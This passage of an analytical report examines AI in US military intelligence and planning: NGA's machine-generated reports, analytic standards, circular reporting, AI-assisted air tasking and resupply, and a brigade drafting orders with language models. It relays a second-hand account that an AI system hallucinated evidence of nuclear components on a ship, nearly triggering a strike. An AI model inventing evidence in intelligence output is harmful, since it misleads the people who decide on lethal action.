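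Hudson wants a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after any strike that causes grave civilian harm. A pause on 28 February would have come too late for the children at Minab, but the US campaign continued for more than five weeks with targets from the same databases. An audit in the first days could have found other records as old as the one for Minab.

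## Machine-generated intelligence reports

Targeting cells and planners work from intelligence products that others prepared, sometimes years earlier, as with the outdated record behind the Minab strike. Software can now write some of these products and send them out before any analyst has read them. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has distributed products this way since at least 2025.

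### From raw reports to an assessment

Suppose a commander wants to know whether an enemy brigade will cross a river this week. The intelligence section breaks the question into observable signs, such as bridging equipment near the bank, and asks for satellite images, drone flights or intercepted radio traffic. Specialists make the results usable by identifying the vehicles in an image or translating a recording. For images, this step is called exploitation.

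An analyst then weighs the reports against each other. NATO forces commonly grade each report twice, with a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility, because a reliable source can pass on a false rumour. The analyst considers other explanations for the evidence and writes a judgement, such as "the brigade will probably cross within three days". A colleague or supervisor usually reviews the judgement before it goes out.

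The same products serve urgent operations and slow planning. NGA (2026) told Congress that it supports both and has staff embedded at every combatant command. At night, an officer on watch at the agency's operations centre is authorised to act without asking its leaders. The centre gives spoken warnings within seconds or minutes and finishes written products the same night, according to a speech by the agency's director that NGA published.

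A hurried warning can stay in the database after the emergency has passed. Suppose the night watch reports possible bridging equipment, and an operations officer sends a drone, which finds logging trucks within an hour. The officer now knows the warning was wrong, but unless someone corrects the database, a planner may find the report three weeks later and count it as evidence that the enemy can cross the river. Although the planner has more time to check the report than the operations officer did, the planner has less reason to think of checking it.

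### What the NGA said it would send

The best-known claim about these products appeared in Politico in September 2025. Michael Hirsh wrote that, according to Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the NGA's director, Maven would start sending "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, produced with large language models, to combatant commanders by June 2026.

Machine-generated intelligence products were already in circulation by June 2025. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that Frank Whitworth, then director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told a conference that month the agency had adopted a standard template for them, labelled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). He wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know that no human had touched the product, so that they could ask more questions.

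Both accounts could be right if the later date referred to reports written by a language model. Software had produced simpler text for some time. Whitworth (2024) described computer vision that "sometimes renders automatic findings and text". The term "machine-generated" covers a sentence such as "12 ships at the pier, up from 9", which only requires a program to fill in two numbers. It also covers a paragraph that merges an image with two agents' reports and explains what they mean, and such a paragraph can go wrong in many more ways.

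The label includes a matrix that shows whether a machine exploited the image, sent out the product, or did both. Software fills in the label from the contents of each product. An NGA spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the agency could not release the template or its full wording, so outsiders can't see whether the label also gives sources or error rates.

Army Lt. Gen. Michele Bredenkamp has since succeeded Whitworth (ODNI's *Intelligence Community, Department of War Welcome LTG Michele Bredenkamp as Director*). The NGA doesn't appear to have announced that it met the June 2026 date. That month Rear Adm. Michael Baker, its associate director for operations, described a more ordinary division of work, in which computer vision goes through an image first and an analyst then works out what it means (MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*). The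 agency's deputy director described getting information to analysts within minutes so that it could quickly reach decision-makers (ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*). Both officials described a process that includes an analyst, though neither ruled out unread reports.

Whitworth was more cautious than the phrase "no human hands" suggests. At the same conference he said that a human may need to double-check the model in targeting, warning and safety of navigation. Two weeks earlier, in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025) had called warning, targeting and safety the core of the agency's work, so his exceptions cover most of what the NGA does. ExecutiveGov (2025) also reports his view that predicted threats need some corroboration before anyone briefs a combatant commander or the president. Routine counts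 of ships and aircraft seem the most likely products to be released without a human reading them first, but the agency hasn't published a list.

### Testing automated reports against the analytic standards

Intelligence Community Directive 203 has set written standards for analysis by US intelligence agencies since 2007. The Director of National Intelligence revised it in 2015. Four of its nine standards are especially hard to meet with software that merges reports.

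One standard requires authors to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods. A language model can attach a reference to every sentence, and another program can confirm that each reference exists. Models sometimes cite a real document for a claim it doesn't contain, which is harder to detect. Credibility is harder still to check, because an analyst may know that an agent has been wrong twice before, but the software may not have access to the file that records this.

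The directive separates likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which is how good the basis for the judgement is. It defines seven likelihood terms, each with a probability range. "Unlikely" means 20–45%, "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. Analysts may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

Computer-vision scores add a third number that readers can confuse with the other two. Suppose a model finds 95% of missile launchers and wrongly flags 1% of other vehicles. In an area with 10 launchers and 9,990 other vehicles, it will flag about 9.5 launchers and 100 other vehicles, so a flagged vehicle has only a 9% chance of being a launcher. The model may still give every flagged vehicle a score of 0.9. Similarly, a language model may write "likely" because the word fits the sentence, and nobody can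 say what probability the word represents until someone has tested how often the model's "likely" statements come true.

The directive also requires analysts to separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. "The image shows four long vehicles under netting" is information, whereas "the battery is preparing to fire" is a judgement. Summaries tend to blur the two because hedges are easy to cut. "Possible launchers" in a report becomes "launchers" in the summary, then "the launchers" in a summary of that summary. Even a box labelled "launcher" on an image is a judgement by the model, although it looks like part of the picture. Fluent writing can hide such errors, a problem that also arises when software drafts orders.

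The requirement to consider alternatives may be the one software meets best. A language model can list five other explanations for the vehicles in seconds, where a tired analyst might stop at one. The list is only useful if it includes evidence that would distinguish between the explanations, such as whether the vehicles have moved since yesterday. It also needs to include deception, since an enemy who knows which signs the model relies on can build decoys to match.

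Human analysts break these standards too, so a fair test would compare machine reports with what busy people write. Invented reports are a danger more distinctive of machines. *The Real Danger of AI* (Johnstone, 2026) relays a CNN report that US aircraft were about to attack a Chinese ship because an AI system had hallucinated evidence of nuclear weapon components on board, and that human intelligence exposed the error. This second-hand account, from a polemical column, gives no details of the system or of who had read its output, and is too weak to support conclusions about the NGA's products. If the account is accurate, an independent source prevented the attack.

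### Three reports from one driver

A subtler failure can occur even when every report is genuine and the software invents nothing. Suppose a lorry driver tells an allied intelligence service that he saw missile crates in a harbour warehouse. An official in that country reads the service's report and mentions it to an American diplomat, who writes to Washington about it. The driver's cousin repeats the story to a local news site.

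An intelligence service, an embassy and a newspaper may each produce a document based on the same witness. If a program summarises the three documents as "Multiple sources confirm that the enemy is storing missiles at the harbour", an officer who reads only the summary will think the claim comes from more than one witness. Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting.

The mistake has a large effect on the officer's estimate. Suppose the officer first thought there was a 20% chance that the warehouse held missiles, and that such a report is three times as likely if the missiles are there as if they aren't. One report raises the chance to 43%, and three independent reports would raise it to 87%. Treating the cousin's retelling of the driver's story as independent evidence therefore moves the estimate from "unlikely" to "very likely" on the directive's scale.

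A list of references wouldn't expose the error, because it would show three documents from three publishers. The officer needs a provenance record that follows each document back to the original observation:

| Document | Date | Where its author got the information | Original observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied intelligence report | 4 May | The driver | Driver 17, at the warehouse on 2 May |
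| Embassy message | 5 May | An official who had read the allied report | Driver 17, at the warehouse on 2 May |
| News article | 6 May | The driver's cousin | Driver 17, at the warehouse on 2 May |

Software can count the different entries in the last column and put "three documents, one original source" at the top of the summary. When an entry is blank, the software should report that the origin is unknown, because treating it as independent would bring back the same error.

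Recording each report's original source is difficult, because intelligence services protect their sources and may refuse to name them even to allies. A code such as "Driver 17" helps if every agency uses the same code for the same source. Otherwise, someone with access to both agencies' files has to confirm that two reports share a source. Software could also look for suspicious similarities, such as the same wrong street name in several reports, but these wouldn't prove a common origin.

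Circular reporting predates language models. Before the 2003 invasion, American agencies judged that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons, relying largely on a single defector code-named Curveball. According to the presidential commission that reviewed the failure in 2005, the Defense Intelligence Agency had already declared one of the apparently corroborating sources a fabricator, but nobody had recalled his report. A provenance record makes such errors easier to repair because it shows every later product that relied on the bad report.

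Automation also creates new loops, because a program may treat a machine-generated report in the database as a new source and cite it as support for the image it came from. The NGA's label could prevent this only if it stays attached to the text. Whitworth described a template that "goes around" each product, but a border on a page is lost when someone copies a sentence into a briefing. The label would need to be part of the data, along with an identifier for the image. The label also wouldn't have helped with the harbour reports, because the matrix Whitworth described records what the machine did, not where the information came from.

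### Showing uncertainty to a commander

Even a sound estimate of uncertainty is useful only if the decision-maker understands it. Two British intelligence organisations, the Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, commissioned the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security to study this. The resulting report, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter, Harland et al., 2024), draws on seven months of research with staff in assessment bodies, intelligence agencies and government departments.

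One study concluded that AI is valuable to analysts but adds to the uncertainty already present in intelligence work. It recommends presenting information in layers, with a main assessment that makes sense to a reader with no technical training, and details of the system's performance and limits available to those who ask. It also recommends standard wording for AI-related caveats and short, optional expert briefings just before important decisions. This seems sensible, but the study relied on what practitioners said and did not measure whether layered reports lead to better decisions. A commander in a hurry may never open the second layer, so a caveat that could change the decision, such as "all three documents come from one man", belongs in the first.

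An earlier study from the same centre, Knack, Carter and Babuta's *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis* (2022), found that how much technical information analysts need depends on the context. An analyst who uses a model to decide which image to open first needs less than one who plans to quote its result to a minister.

Experiments give some guidance on whether reports should express probabilities in numbers or words. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) gave national security professionals scenarios that used one or the other. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. This undermines the common worry that numbers make decision-makers overconfident, though using numbers did increase overconfidence when participants had to estimate the probabilities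 themselves.

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2024) tested how a language model's expressions of uncertainty affected 404 people answering medical questions. First-person expressions of uncertainty led participants to agree with the model less often and answer more questions correctly. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear" had a weaker effect, which is a problem for intelligence reports because they are nearly always impersonal.

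Warning people that a model is unsure doesn't always improve their decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), participants predicted strangers' incomes with help from a model. Seeing the model's confidence helped them judge when to trust it, but their final predictions were no more accurate. Knowing that the model is unsure doesn't give people a better answer if they know nothing the model doesn't. For an officer, "the model often mistakes cranes for launchers in ports, and there is only one image" is probably more useful than "62% confidence", because it suggests what to look for next.

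None of these participants were commanders in a crisis, and the two experiments with AI advice used members of the public. The results are therefore better evidence about how to word a caveat than about how much a commander would heed it.

### The case for automation

The NGA has far more images than its analysts can study. Whitworth said in his 2025 keynote that the agency gets millions of detections a day. At ten seconds each, checking one million would take about 2,800 hours, enough to fill the eight-hour shifts of nearly 350 analysts. In an interview hosted by Audioboom, he said that the amount of data had grown substantially over 15 years while the number of people assigned to it had not. *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement* makes a similar case to Congress and asks for AI to process "exponentially increasing volumes of geospatial data".

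The realistic alternative to an unread report is therefore often no report. For example, a machine's count of the aircraft at a minor airfield may be wrong, but it may be the only count anyone has made that week.

Speed is another benefit. According to Whitworth, automation cut the time needed to produce a map from about two months to 20 minutes. He also said the best measure of a year's progress in targeting is how quickly the models reach a conclusion. That measure, like the efficiency measure at XVIII Airborne Corps, leaves out accuracy.

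Software can also be more consistent, because a program applies the same rule at any hour. The agency's maritime safety office handles 1,100 automated messages a day, with 35% fewer data-entry errors than before. But a program also repeats its mistakes, as one of the DASH 2 tools did.

### When a report can go out unread

Whether a report needs an analyst depends on what it claims and what the recipient could do with it:

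| Product | Send it unread? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Daily count of ships in a well-photographed port | Yes | The claim is narrow, analysts can measure the error rate, and tomorrow's image may correct it |
| Warning of possible rocket launchers near friendly troops | Yes, marked unconfirmed, while an analyst checks | Taking shelter is easy to reverse, and waiting could cost lives |
| Identification of a building as a military target | No | An error could kill civilians, and a fixed building can usually wait |
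| Summary of several agents' reports | No | The software may not know who the sources are or whether they are independent |
| Judgement about what the enemy intends | No | There is rarely a set of known answers to test the model against |

The second row differs from Whitworth's list, which groups warning with targeting as cases where a human may need to check first. A warning loses its value within minutes, but it is safe to send before a human check only if the recipients use it to protect themselves. An artillery unit that treated the same message as permission to fire would be using it as a targeting product, so the message should state what it may be used for.

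Even when a model makes only narrow claims, someone has to test it in the conditions where staffs will use it. The NGA has started to accredit AI models for geospatial intelligence, and by May 2025 it had approved two. In AFCEA's *Terabytes From Space* (2025), Whitworth says he wants to keep unsuitable AI out of the combatant commands, but without an approval process "where everyone sits and waits". He notes that the law gives his agency only a coordinating role in these standards. Accrediting a model can't guarantee that each of its reports is accurate. Maven's users saw an algorithm perform worse when the weather changed, so the software should send a report to an analyst whenever conditions differ from those in the tests.

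Once the reports are in use, analysts also need to keep checking a random sample. If they examine 300 reports and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. At 1,000 reports a day, that could still mean up to ten wrong ones daily. Someone must have the authority to withdraw each wrong report and must have a list of everyone who received it, including planners who may not open it for three weeks.

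## Air tasking and ammunition resupply: plans made over one to three days

Most air strikes and ammunition deliveries follow plans that a staff makes one to three days ahead. Several people have time to check each plan, but its information can go out of date before it is carried out. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose an AI decision-support system for each of these jobs. Neither system exists as they describe it, although some parts may be in development, so the benefits they expect are estimates based mainly on Maven's record in ground fires and on the software that parcel companies use.

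### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

The joint air tasking cycle turns a commander's guidance into a day of flying. Its main product is the air tasking order, which lists every mission for one 24-hour period. US joint doctrine from 2018 divides the cycle into six stages:

| Stage | Hours before flying starts | What the staff does | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | Turns the commander's guidance into priorities for air operations | Air operations directive |
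| Target development and nomination | 60 to 36 | Collects proposed targets and ranks them | Prioritised target list |
| Weapon choice and allocation | 48 to 18 | Chooses weapons for each target, then assigns aircraft, crews and tankers | Master air attack plan, due at 24 hours |
| Order production | 18 to 12 | Adds call signs, radio frequencies, refuelling times and routes | Air tasking order, special instructions and airspace control order |
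| Execution | 0, lasting 24 hours | Directs the missions and handles changes | Completed flights |
| Assessment | During and after the flying | Judges what the strikes achieved | Damage assessments for the next target list |

The hours are a guide, and the exact timing depends on the commanders' own procedures, according to *Joint Air Operations Planning*, a reprint of doctrine from The Lightning Press. A new order takes effect every day, so a headquarters always has several in preparation. *Analyzing the Air Operations Center (AOC) Air Tasking Order (ATO) Process*, a 2005 thesis by three Air Force majors, Conner, Lambertson and Roberson, counted five in progress at once. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compared the thesis with the Air Force's 2024 manual and found that the process and its timing had hardly changed.

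Commanders have long found the cycle too slow. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the two CSET authors watched Gen. Tommy Franks grow frustrated at waiting three or four days to hit a few dozen targets that had become priorities. His staff already knew where the targets were but couldn't fit them into the plans for the next day or two.

### Why software suits allocation better than weapon choice

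Allocation means deciding which aircraft, crew, tanker and escort will go to which target, and when. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare it to parcel delivery, with bases as the warehouses, weapons as the parcels and targets as the addresses. FedEx, UPS and Amazon use scheduling algorithms to solve such problems every day.

These algorithms work because people can write the problem down as numbers and rules. The program needs a list of missions in order of priority, a list of available aircraft and crews, and constraints, such as the amount of fuel each tanker can supply. It also needs a score to improve, perhaps the number of high-priority targets that aircraft can reach. A typical program builds a schedule that breaks none of the rules, then tries changes, such as swapping two aircraft, and keeps those that raise the score. People find this kind of scheduling hard because the number of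 combinations grows quickly. There are more than 3.6 million ways to pair ten aircraft with ten targets, not counting the choice of tankers.

The advantage is greatest when something changes late. If a radar site becomes urgent 20 hours before flying starts, planners may have to move two fighters to it from their planned target, which then needs another pair. The new pair must refuel at 10:40, when the tanker is scheduled to refuel a bomber. Except in the simplest cases, planners don't have time to trace such changes through the whole schedule by hand. Software could do it in minutes and show the commander which targets would lose their aircraft.

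Parts of a schedule are also easy to check. A second program can confirm that the schedule never assigns the same tanker fuel twice, without access to the method that produced it. As with ranked options in battle management, it is much harder to tell whether the score reflects what the commander wants. A program that scores schedules by the number of targets hit may leave out one difficult target that matters more than five easy ones. The parcel comparison is also weaker in war, because an enemy can shoot at the aircraft and may learn to predict a schedule that always picks the most efficient route.

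Weapon choice depends more on judgement. A commander may want a building out of use for a week, out of use for good, or left standing with its contents destroyed, and each aim can call for a different weapon. Planners must also consider the harm to people nearby. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI tools are unlikely to make these judgements reliably, so they would have software collect the facts about weapons, aircraft and crews and leave the choice to experienced people. A DASH tool's failure to account for cloud when it proposed an infrared weapon supports their caution.

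The two jobs are hard to separate completely. If the scheduler runs short of one type of missile, someone must choose another weapon for the remaining targets and estimate the civilian harm again. A very fast scheduler could therefore create this work faster than the weapons planners can do it.

### When allocation takes three hours

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that allocation now takes 12 to 18 hours and might take only a few hours with software. The software would produce a schedule in minutes, and people would spend the rest of the time reviewing and adjusting it.

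The table below uses the timeline in Conner and colleagues to estimate the effect on the whole cycle. Their hours are notional and assume a large war with 600 flights a day. The middle case cuts allocation from 12 hours to three. The final column also assumes, as an illustration, that software does most of the clerical work in the other steps.

| Step | Current hours | Faster allocation only | Faster clerical work too |
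|---|---|---|---|
| Update the plan and issue guidance | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Propose targets | 13 | 13 | 4 |
| Check and merge the proposals | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Review the draft target list | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Prepare and brief the air commander, who approves the list | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Hand over to the attack planners | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Allocate aircraft and approve the plan | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Write and check the order | 12 | 12 | 2 |
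| Squadrons prepare to fly | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| **Total** | **72** | **63** | **38** |

Faster allocation alone saves nine hours of the 72-hour cycle. If the step really takes 18 hours today, it would save 15 hours and the cycle would still last 57. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that their system would speed up steps that consume 60 of the 72 hours, but they seem to have added together steps that overlap. Those steps run from 60 hours before flying to 12 hours before, a span of 48 hours.

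In the 38-hour version, 20 hours pass between the guidance and the release of the order. People spend about 14 of them on review and approval: five on the draft target list, four on the commander's briefing, three on the schedule and two on the final check. To reach a 24-hour cycle, a commander would need to save another 14 hours. If the guidance and the squadrons' work still took 18 hours, the clerical work would fill the remaining six, leaving no time to review the targets.

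Some reviews are already short. The notional timeline gives the lawyers one hour to review the draft target list. The cycle routinely handles hundreds of targets, and a list of 300 leaves 12 seconds for each. The lawyers presumably know many of the targets from earlier work and concentrate on the doubtful ones, but they could hardly do the review in half the time.

Conner and colleagues called three of the review meetings largely redundant and recommended replacing them with one. The three were for lawyers and coalition partners, representatives of the different services, and senior planners. A single meeting could work just as well if the same people came and had time to read the list first, but three meetings give people three chances to notice an error, such as a building on the list that is now a clinic.

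A headquarters could also keep the reviews and spend the saved time waiting for newer information. The target list now closes 36 hours before flying. Saving nine hours on allocation would let it close 27 hours before, so the intelligence on every target could be nine hours newer. This seems a better use of the software than replanning the whole day whenever priorities change, because each new version of the list would need its own legal and intelligence checks.

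Order production needs checking too, even though Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect it to become almost a push-button job. The order contains friend-or-foe codes like those missing from the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado, and errors in them can be fatal. Software should make fewer copying mistakes than tired people, but one wrong setting could affect every aircraft on the list. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would use language models only for narrower jobs, such as drafting the special instructions and preparing versions of the documents that allies may see.

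### Four steps from a forecast to a truck

Better targeting software lets artillery units fire sooner and run out of ammunition sooner. Resupply has four steps, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would add to Maven at each of them:

| Step | How staffs do it now | What the proposal would add |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Estimate demand from the pace of operations, the planned targets and the enemy's situation | A forecast that uses the targets already in Maven |
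| Stock reports | Collect each unit's figures for ammunition held, ammunition used and likely needs up to 72 hours ahead | Digital reports that update in near real time |
| Order | Check the reports, find out what the depots have and write the order by hand | An up-to-date draft order that waits for a commander's approval |
| Distribution | Find trucks, crews and roads, and consult commanders whose areas the convoys will cross | A live route map and software that plans deliveries |

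The stock reports that the other steps depend on are unreliable. In *The Trouble with LOGSTATs*, Barron (2025) draws on her work as a logistics trainer at Fort Irwin in California to describe platoons that run out of time to count their supplies and report "no change", messages that never arrive, and staffs that add up figures without checking whether they make sense. An older U.S. Army article, *Using LOGSTAT reporting to train as we fight*, covers six consecutive exercises at another training centre and puts the "reporting status" of brigades' stock reports below 48%. This figure probably means that fewer than half of the expected reports came in.

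Bad reports send soldiers on unnecessary trips. In an example from Barron, each battalion in a brigade asks for 5,000 gallons of fuel that it has no room to store. The brigade then requests more than 15,000 gallons from its division, which sends four fuel trucks and eight soldiers. Each battalion's support company also sends an extra truck with two soldiers. A telephone call to the units could have prevented all these trips.

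Forecasts can be wrong even when units count correctly. One Army planning spreadsheet assumes that a unit has all its authorised equipment and that everything works. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon's inspector general had found a brigade's worth of Bradley fighting vehicles in Europe unusable, although the Army had initially reported them as fit to fight. Planners using a forecast based on those records could order fuel and ammunition for unusable vehicles.

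### The draft order that waits for approval

The draft order would change whenever a unit fired, a depot reported new stock or the fires staff added a target. A commander would decide when to send it. This is a sensible division of work, because the software does the calculations and a person accepts responsibility for moving scarce ammunition between units.

Because the draft updates constantly, a logistics officer may read it at 14:00 and recommend it to the commander, who sends it at 14:20 after the figures have changed. The software would need to freeze the version under review and mark any later changes. It should also show the age of each stock report, so the officer can see that a battery's count of 400 shells dates from yesterday morning.

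Barron recommends that staff compare each stock report with their own forecast and call the unit when the two disagree. An automated system could easily weaken this check by filling in a missing stock report with yesterday's total minus the forecast consumption. The report and the forecast would then always agree, and nobody would have a reason to call. Estimated figures therefore need a clear label. Calling ten units for five minutes each takes 50 minutes, which a staff can spare if the software has just saved it several hours.

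### How a wrong forecast does harm

A mistaken forecast usually harms people later and less visibly than a mistaken strike. For example, software might predict on Monday that an artillery battalion will fire 1,000 shells on Thursday, without accounting for a new plan of attack that calls for 1,600. A commander approves a resupply order based on the forecast on Tuesday, and the trucks arrive on Wednesday. On Thursday afternoon the guns run out of shells, and an infantry company that asks for artillery support doesn't get any.

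The official record may show only that the company lost soldiers to enemy fire. To find the cause of the ammunition shortage, investigators would first have to suspect the forecast, then reconstruct the information in the system three days earlier. A wrong strike is easier to investigate because it leaves damage at a known place and time, along with an order that someone approved.

The shortage can also make later forecasts less accurate. The battalion fired 1,000 shells because it had no more, so the consumption record matches Monday's prediction. A model trained on that record would find no error in the forecast and might underestimate demand again. Units would need to report the missions they refused or cut short, as well as the shells they fired.

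A forecast can predict the right total of ammunition but the wrong mix of types. In lessons reprinted by StrategyPage, the US 3rd Infantry Division recorded after the 2003 invasion of Iraq that tank battalions had found high-explosive rounds more versatile than armour-piercing ones. Demand also changes as a war goes on, so a model that worked well in one phase may mislead a staff in the next. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Army Leaders Say Data is Key to Tackling Contested Logistics*, Col. Chris Hill, the data chief at Army Materiel Command, says his organisation had probably made five major changes to its analytic approach because of developments in the war in Ukraine.

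People usually have a chance to correct these errors. Barron writes that a staff that spots a shortage 24 to 48 hours ahead normally has time to move supplies between units or ask a higher headquarters for help. A staff that learns of it only when the unit has almost run out may have to halt the operation. The most useful check therefore comes about two days before the guns need the shells, when nothing appears wrong yet.

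### Getting the data, and getting it right

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco conclude that the main obstacle to both systems is access to data. Parcel companies already run software on the scale the proposals need, although adapting it for war would take a lot of work. They also know where their vehicles, parcels and drivers are. The US military has comparable information about its own forces, but much of it sits in spreadsheets and slides that individual units keep for themselves.

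One of their examples involves a target that requires four long-range missiles. A squadron has two F-35s that can carry two missiles each, and two pilots are free. The schedule looks possible, but the pilots need a qualification to use that missile. Unless the system has the pilots' training records, someone must call the squadron to check that they have it. The authors argue that the military should stop treating such records as routine administration, because a mission's success can depend on them.

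Units are understandably reluctant to share their data because they worry that outsiders will misread it, find mistakes in it or overlook its limits. The Pentagon has tried to overcome this reluctance for at least 20 years. A defence review in 2006 called for common data standards, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the services to make their data available through shared catalogues. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the military has become much better at sharing intelligence and the positions of its own units, but has made little progress in sharing data on ammunition stocks, truck drivers and pilots' qualifications. They see stronger support from senior leaders than ever before. Given the record, the latest order may still not be enough.

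Access also won't make the data correct. Barron thinks units' uncertainty about what to count is a bigger problem than how they send their reports. For instance, a battalion may leave out the 24,000 gallons of fuel already in its vehicles. A digital form would deliver the wrong total faster and to more people. In the 1990s the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, had already linked inaccurate Army equipment records to delays in distribution. The CSET paper is probably right that software is the easier part, but the services will need to agree on definitions and check counts as well as share their data.

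### Tools that staffs already have

The Air Force's main replacement for the ageing system that writes air tasking orders is the Kessel Run All Domain Operations Suite (KRADOS), a set of cloud-based programs. It was first used operationally in May 2021, at an air operations centre in Qatar, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's topic page *air tasking order*. In July 2026 Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco listed seven newer tools, including KRADOS, ARTIV, which helps to plan airlift, and Puckboard, which schedules crews. They believed that only KRADOS worked with live data in real operations centres, but cautioned that secrecy limited what they knew.

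Their account gives no figures for the hours KRADOS has saved or the errors it has prevented, so it can't confirm their estimate for allocation. Several senior headquarters have started to brief commanders directly from Maven instead of making slides, which should reduce the risk of discussing an outdated target list. A planner working from a separate copy can miss that a target has moved to the no-strike list.

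Barron describes two logistics forecasting tools that units can download and a third, Mercury, that the Army was still developing in early 2025. Mercury lets staffs at different levels share a forecast, but it needs an internet connection, which units near the fighting often lack. For battalions and smaller units, she recommends calculating by hand from published planning factors because this works without a network or a computer.

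### Fewer people and less time

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that officers may think less critically when software does more of the work. Automation bias may also lead them to skip checks they assume the software has already made. The software may fail because its data is incomplete or misleading, or because conditions differ from those in its training. Good design, training and testing could reduce these risks.

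Pressure to cut people and review time may be harder to resist because it comes from the commanders who are supposed to protect both. The authors list smaller staffs among the benefits of their proposals, but they also warn that leaders who see software assemble a plan in minutes may underestimate how many people and how much time the remaining judgements require. As with Maven's smaller targeting cell, some of the people removed may have been the ones catching mistakes.

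Some of the saved labour should probably go towards relieving the existing staff. Conner and colleagues found that most air operations centres were badly short of staff, and calculated that two of the planning teams sometimes needed twice as many people as they had when orders overlapped. Their figures are more than 20 years old, so a commander would need a new count before deciding how many people to move elsewhere.

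A smaller staff also has more difficulty when the system fails. The people who remain must be able to build a schedule or forecast by hand, and Barron notes that forecasting skills fade quickly without practice. A headquarters could test these skills during an exercise by switching the software off for one full cycle and checking whether the staff can still produce a safe order on time.

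## A brigade staff writes its orders with AI

In April 2026 an American infantry brigade used language models to turn the orders it received into orders for its own units, a job every headquarters has. The 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division was at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where visiting brigades fight mock battles against a resident opposing force nicknamed Geronimo. Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie (2026), all officers on the brigade's staff, report in *Artificial Staff, Human Command* that the staff produced three complete brigade orders in about 23 hours each. The brigade's commander, Col. Ryan Bell, discussed the exercise with reporters in June, and Wright (2026) transcribed the interview in *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation*.

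### Why planning time is scarce

The 23 hours matter because every level of command applies the one-third/two-thirds rule, keeping a third of the time it receives, so a late brigade order leaves less time for every unit below. Suppose a brigade must act in 72 hours. If it spends 24 hours on its order, a battalion can spend 16 on its own plan and a company nearly 11, which leaves the platoons about 21 to plan, rehearse and dig in. If the brigade takes 36 hours, the platoons have only 16.

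In *Planning*, Pitts (2025), a retired colonel who observed exercises in Germany, found that staffs there consistently broke the rule by failing to leave their subordinates two-thirds of the available time. He blamed inexperience and a lack of standard procedures and ready-made formats. The Center for Army Lessons Learned points out that practising with four to eight hours to plan doesn't prepare junior leaders to plan in one or two.

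A brigade plans through the military decision-making process. It has seven steps, which Warrior Rising's *About the Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP)* lists, and the brigade used AI in some of them:

| Step | What the staff does | Reported use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt of mission | Reads the division's order and sends the battalions a warning order, an early notice of what is coming | Listing tasks and deadlines |
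| Mission analysis | Works out what the order requires and what stands in the way | Drafting the analysis |
| Course of action development | Builds possible plans | None |
| Course of action analysis | Tests the plans in a wargame | Asking about weak points |
| Comparison | Weighs the plans against each other | None |
| Approval | The commander chooses | None |
| Orders production | Writes the order and its supporting documents | Drafting the order and keeping the documents consistent |

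### Five uses

In their Modern War Institute article, the officers say they first gave the division's order to a tool that listed the order's stated and implied tasks, the limits on the brigade and the deadlines. The staff checked the list and sent a complete warning order within an hour. Bell told reporters it took under half an hour, though he may have meant a different order or the fastest one.

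A separate tool then drafted the mission analysis, so the operations officer had a working document for the briefing instead of a folder of notes. People still had to confirm which tasks were essential and judge the assumptions and risks.

The officers consider their third use the most important. In the twelfth hour of one planning cycle, the lead plans officer stood at a map and talked through a defensive operation for about 20 minutes, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. Software transcribed the discussion, and half an hour later another tool had turned the transcript into a draft order in the Army's format. Pitts notes that the Army's planning manual proposes spending 30% of the time on mission analysis and 20% on developing courses of action. A staff with 24 hours would therefore finish those steps in the twelfth hour, which is when this officer began to speak.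 The tools probably saved time mostly in writing the order, and don't seem to have sped up the earlier thinking much.

Every change to a plan means updating its timelines, task lists and rehearsal materials. The brigade's tools drafted these documents and helped keep them consistent. This saves a lot of tedious work but can also hide mistakes. When two officers update two documents by hand, a mismatch between the documents may reveal an error. Software can copy the same wrong time into both.

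Finally, the brigade's executive officer had a tool write awkward questions about the plan, such as what would happen to the artillery schedule if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early. This use seems particularly safe, because a bad question wastes only a minute. It also addresses a problem Pitts describes, in which staffs wargame in the middle of the night and tired participants keep answering "no change".

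Bell's intelligence section also put more than 25,000 drone reports through its own bot in ten days. Reading them at a minute each would have taken about 42 hours of work a day, nearly all the working time of four analysts on 12-hour shifts. Bell didn't say how often anyone compared the bot's output with the original reports.

### What the officers kept for people

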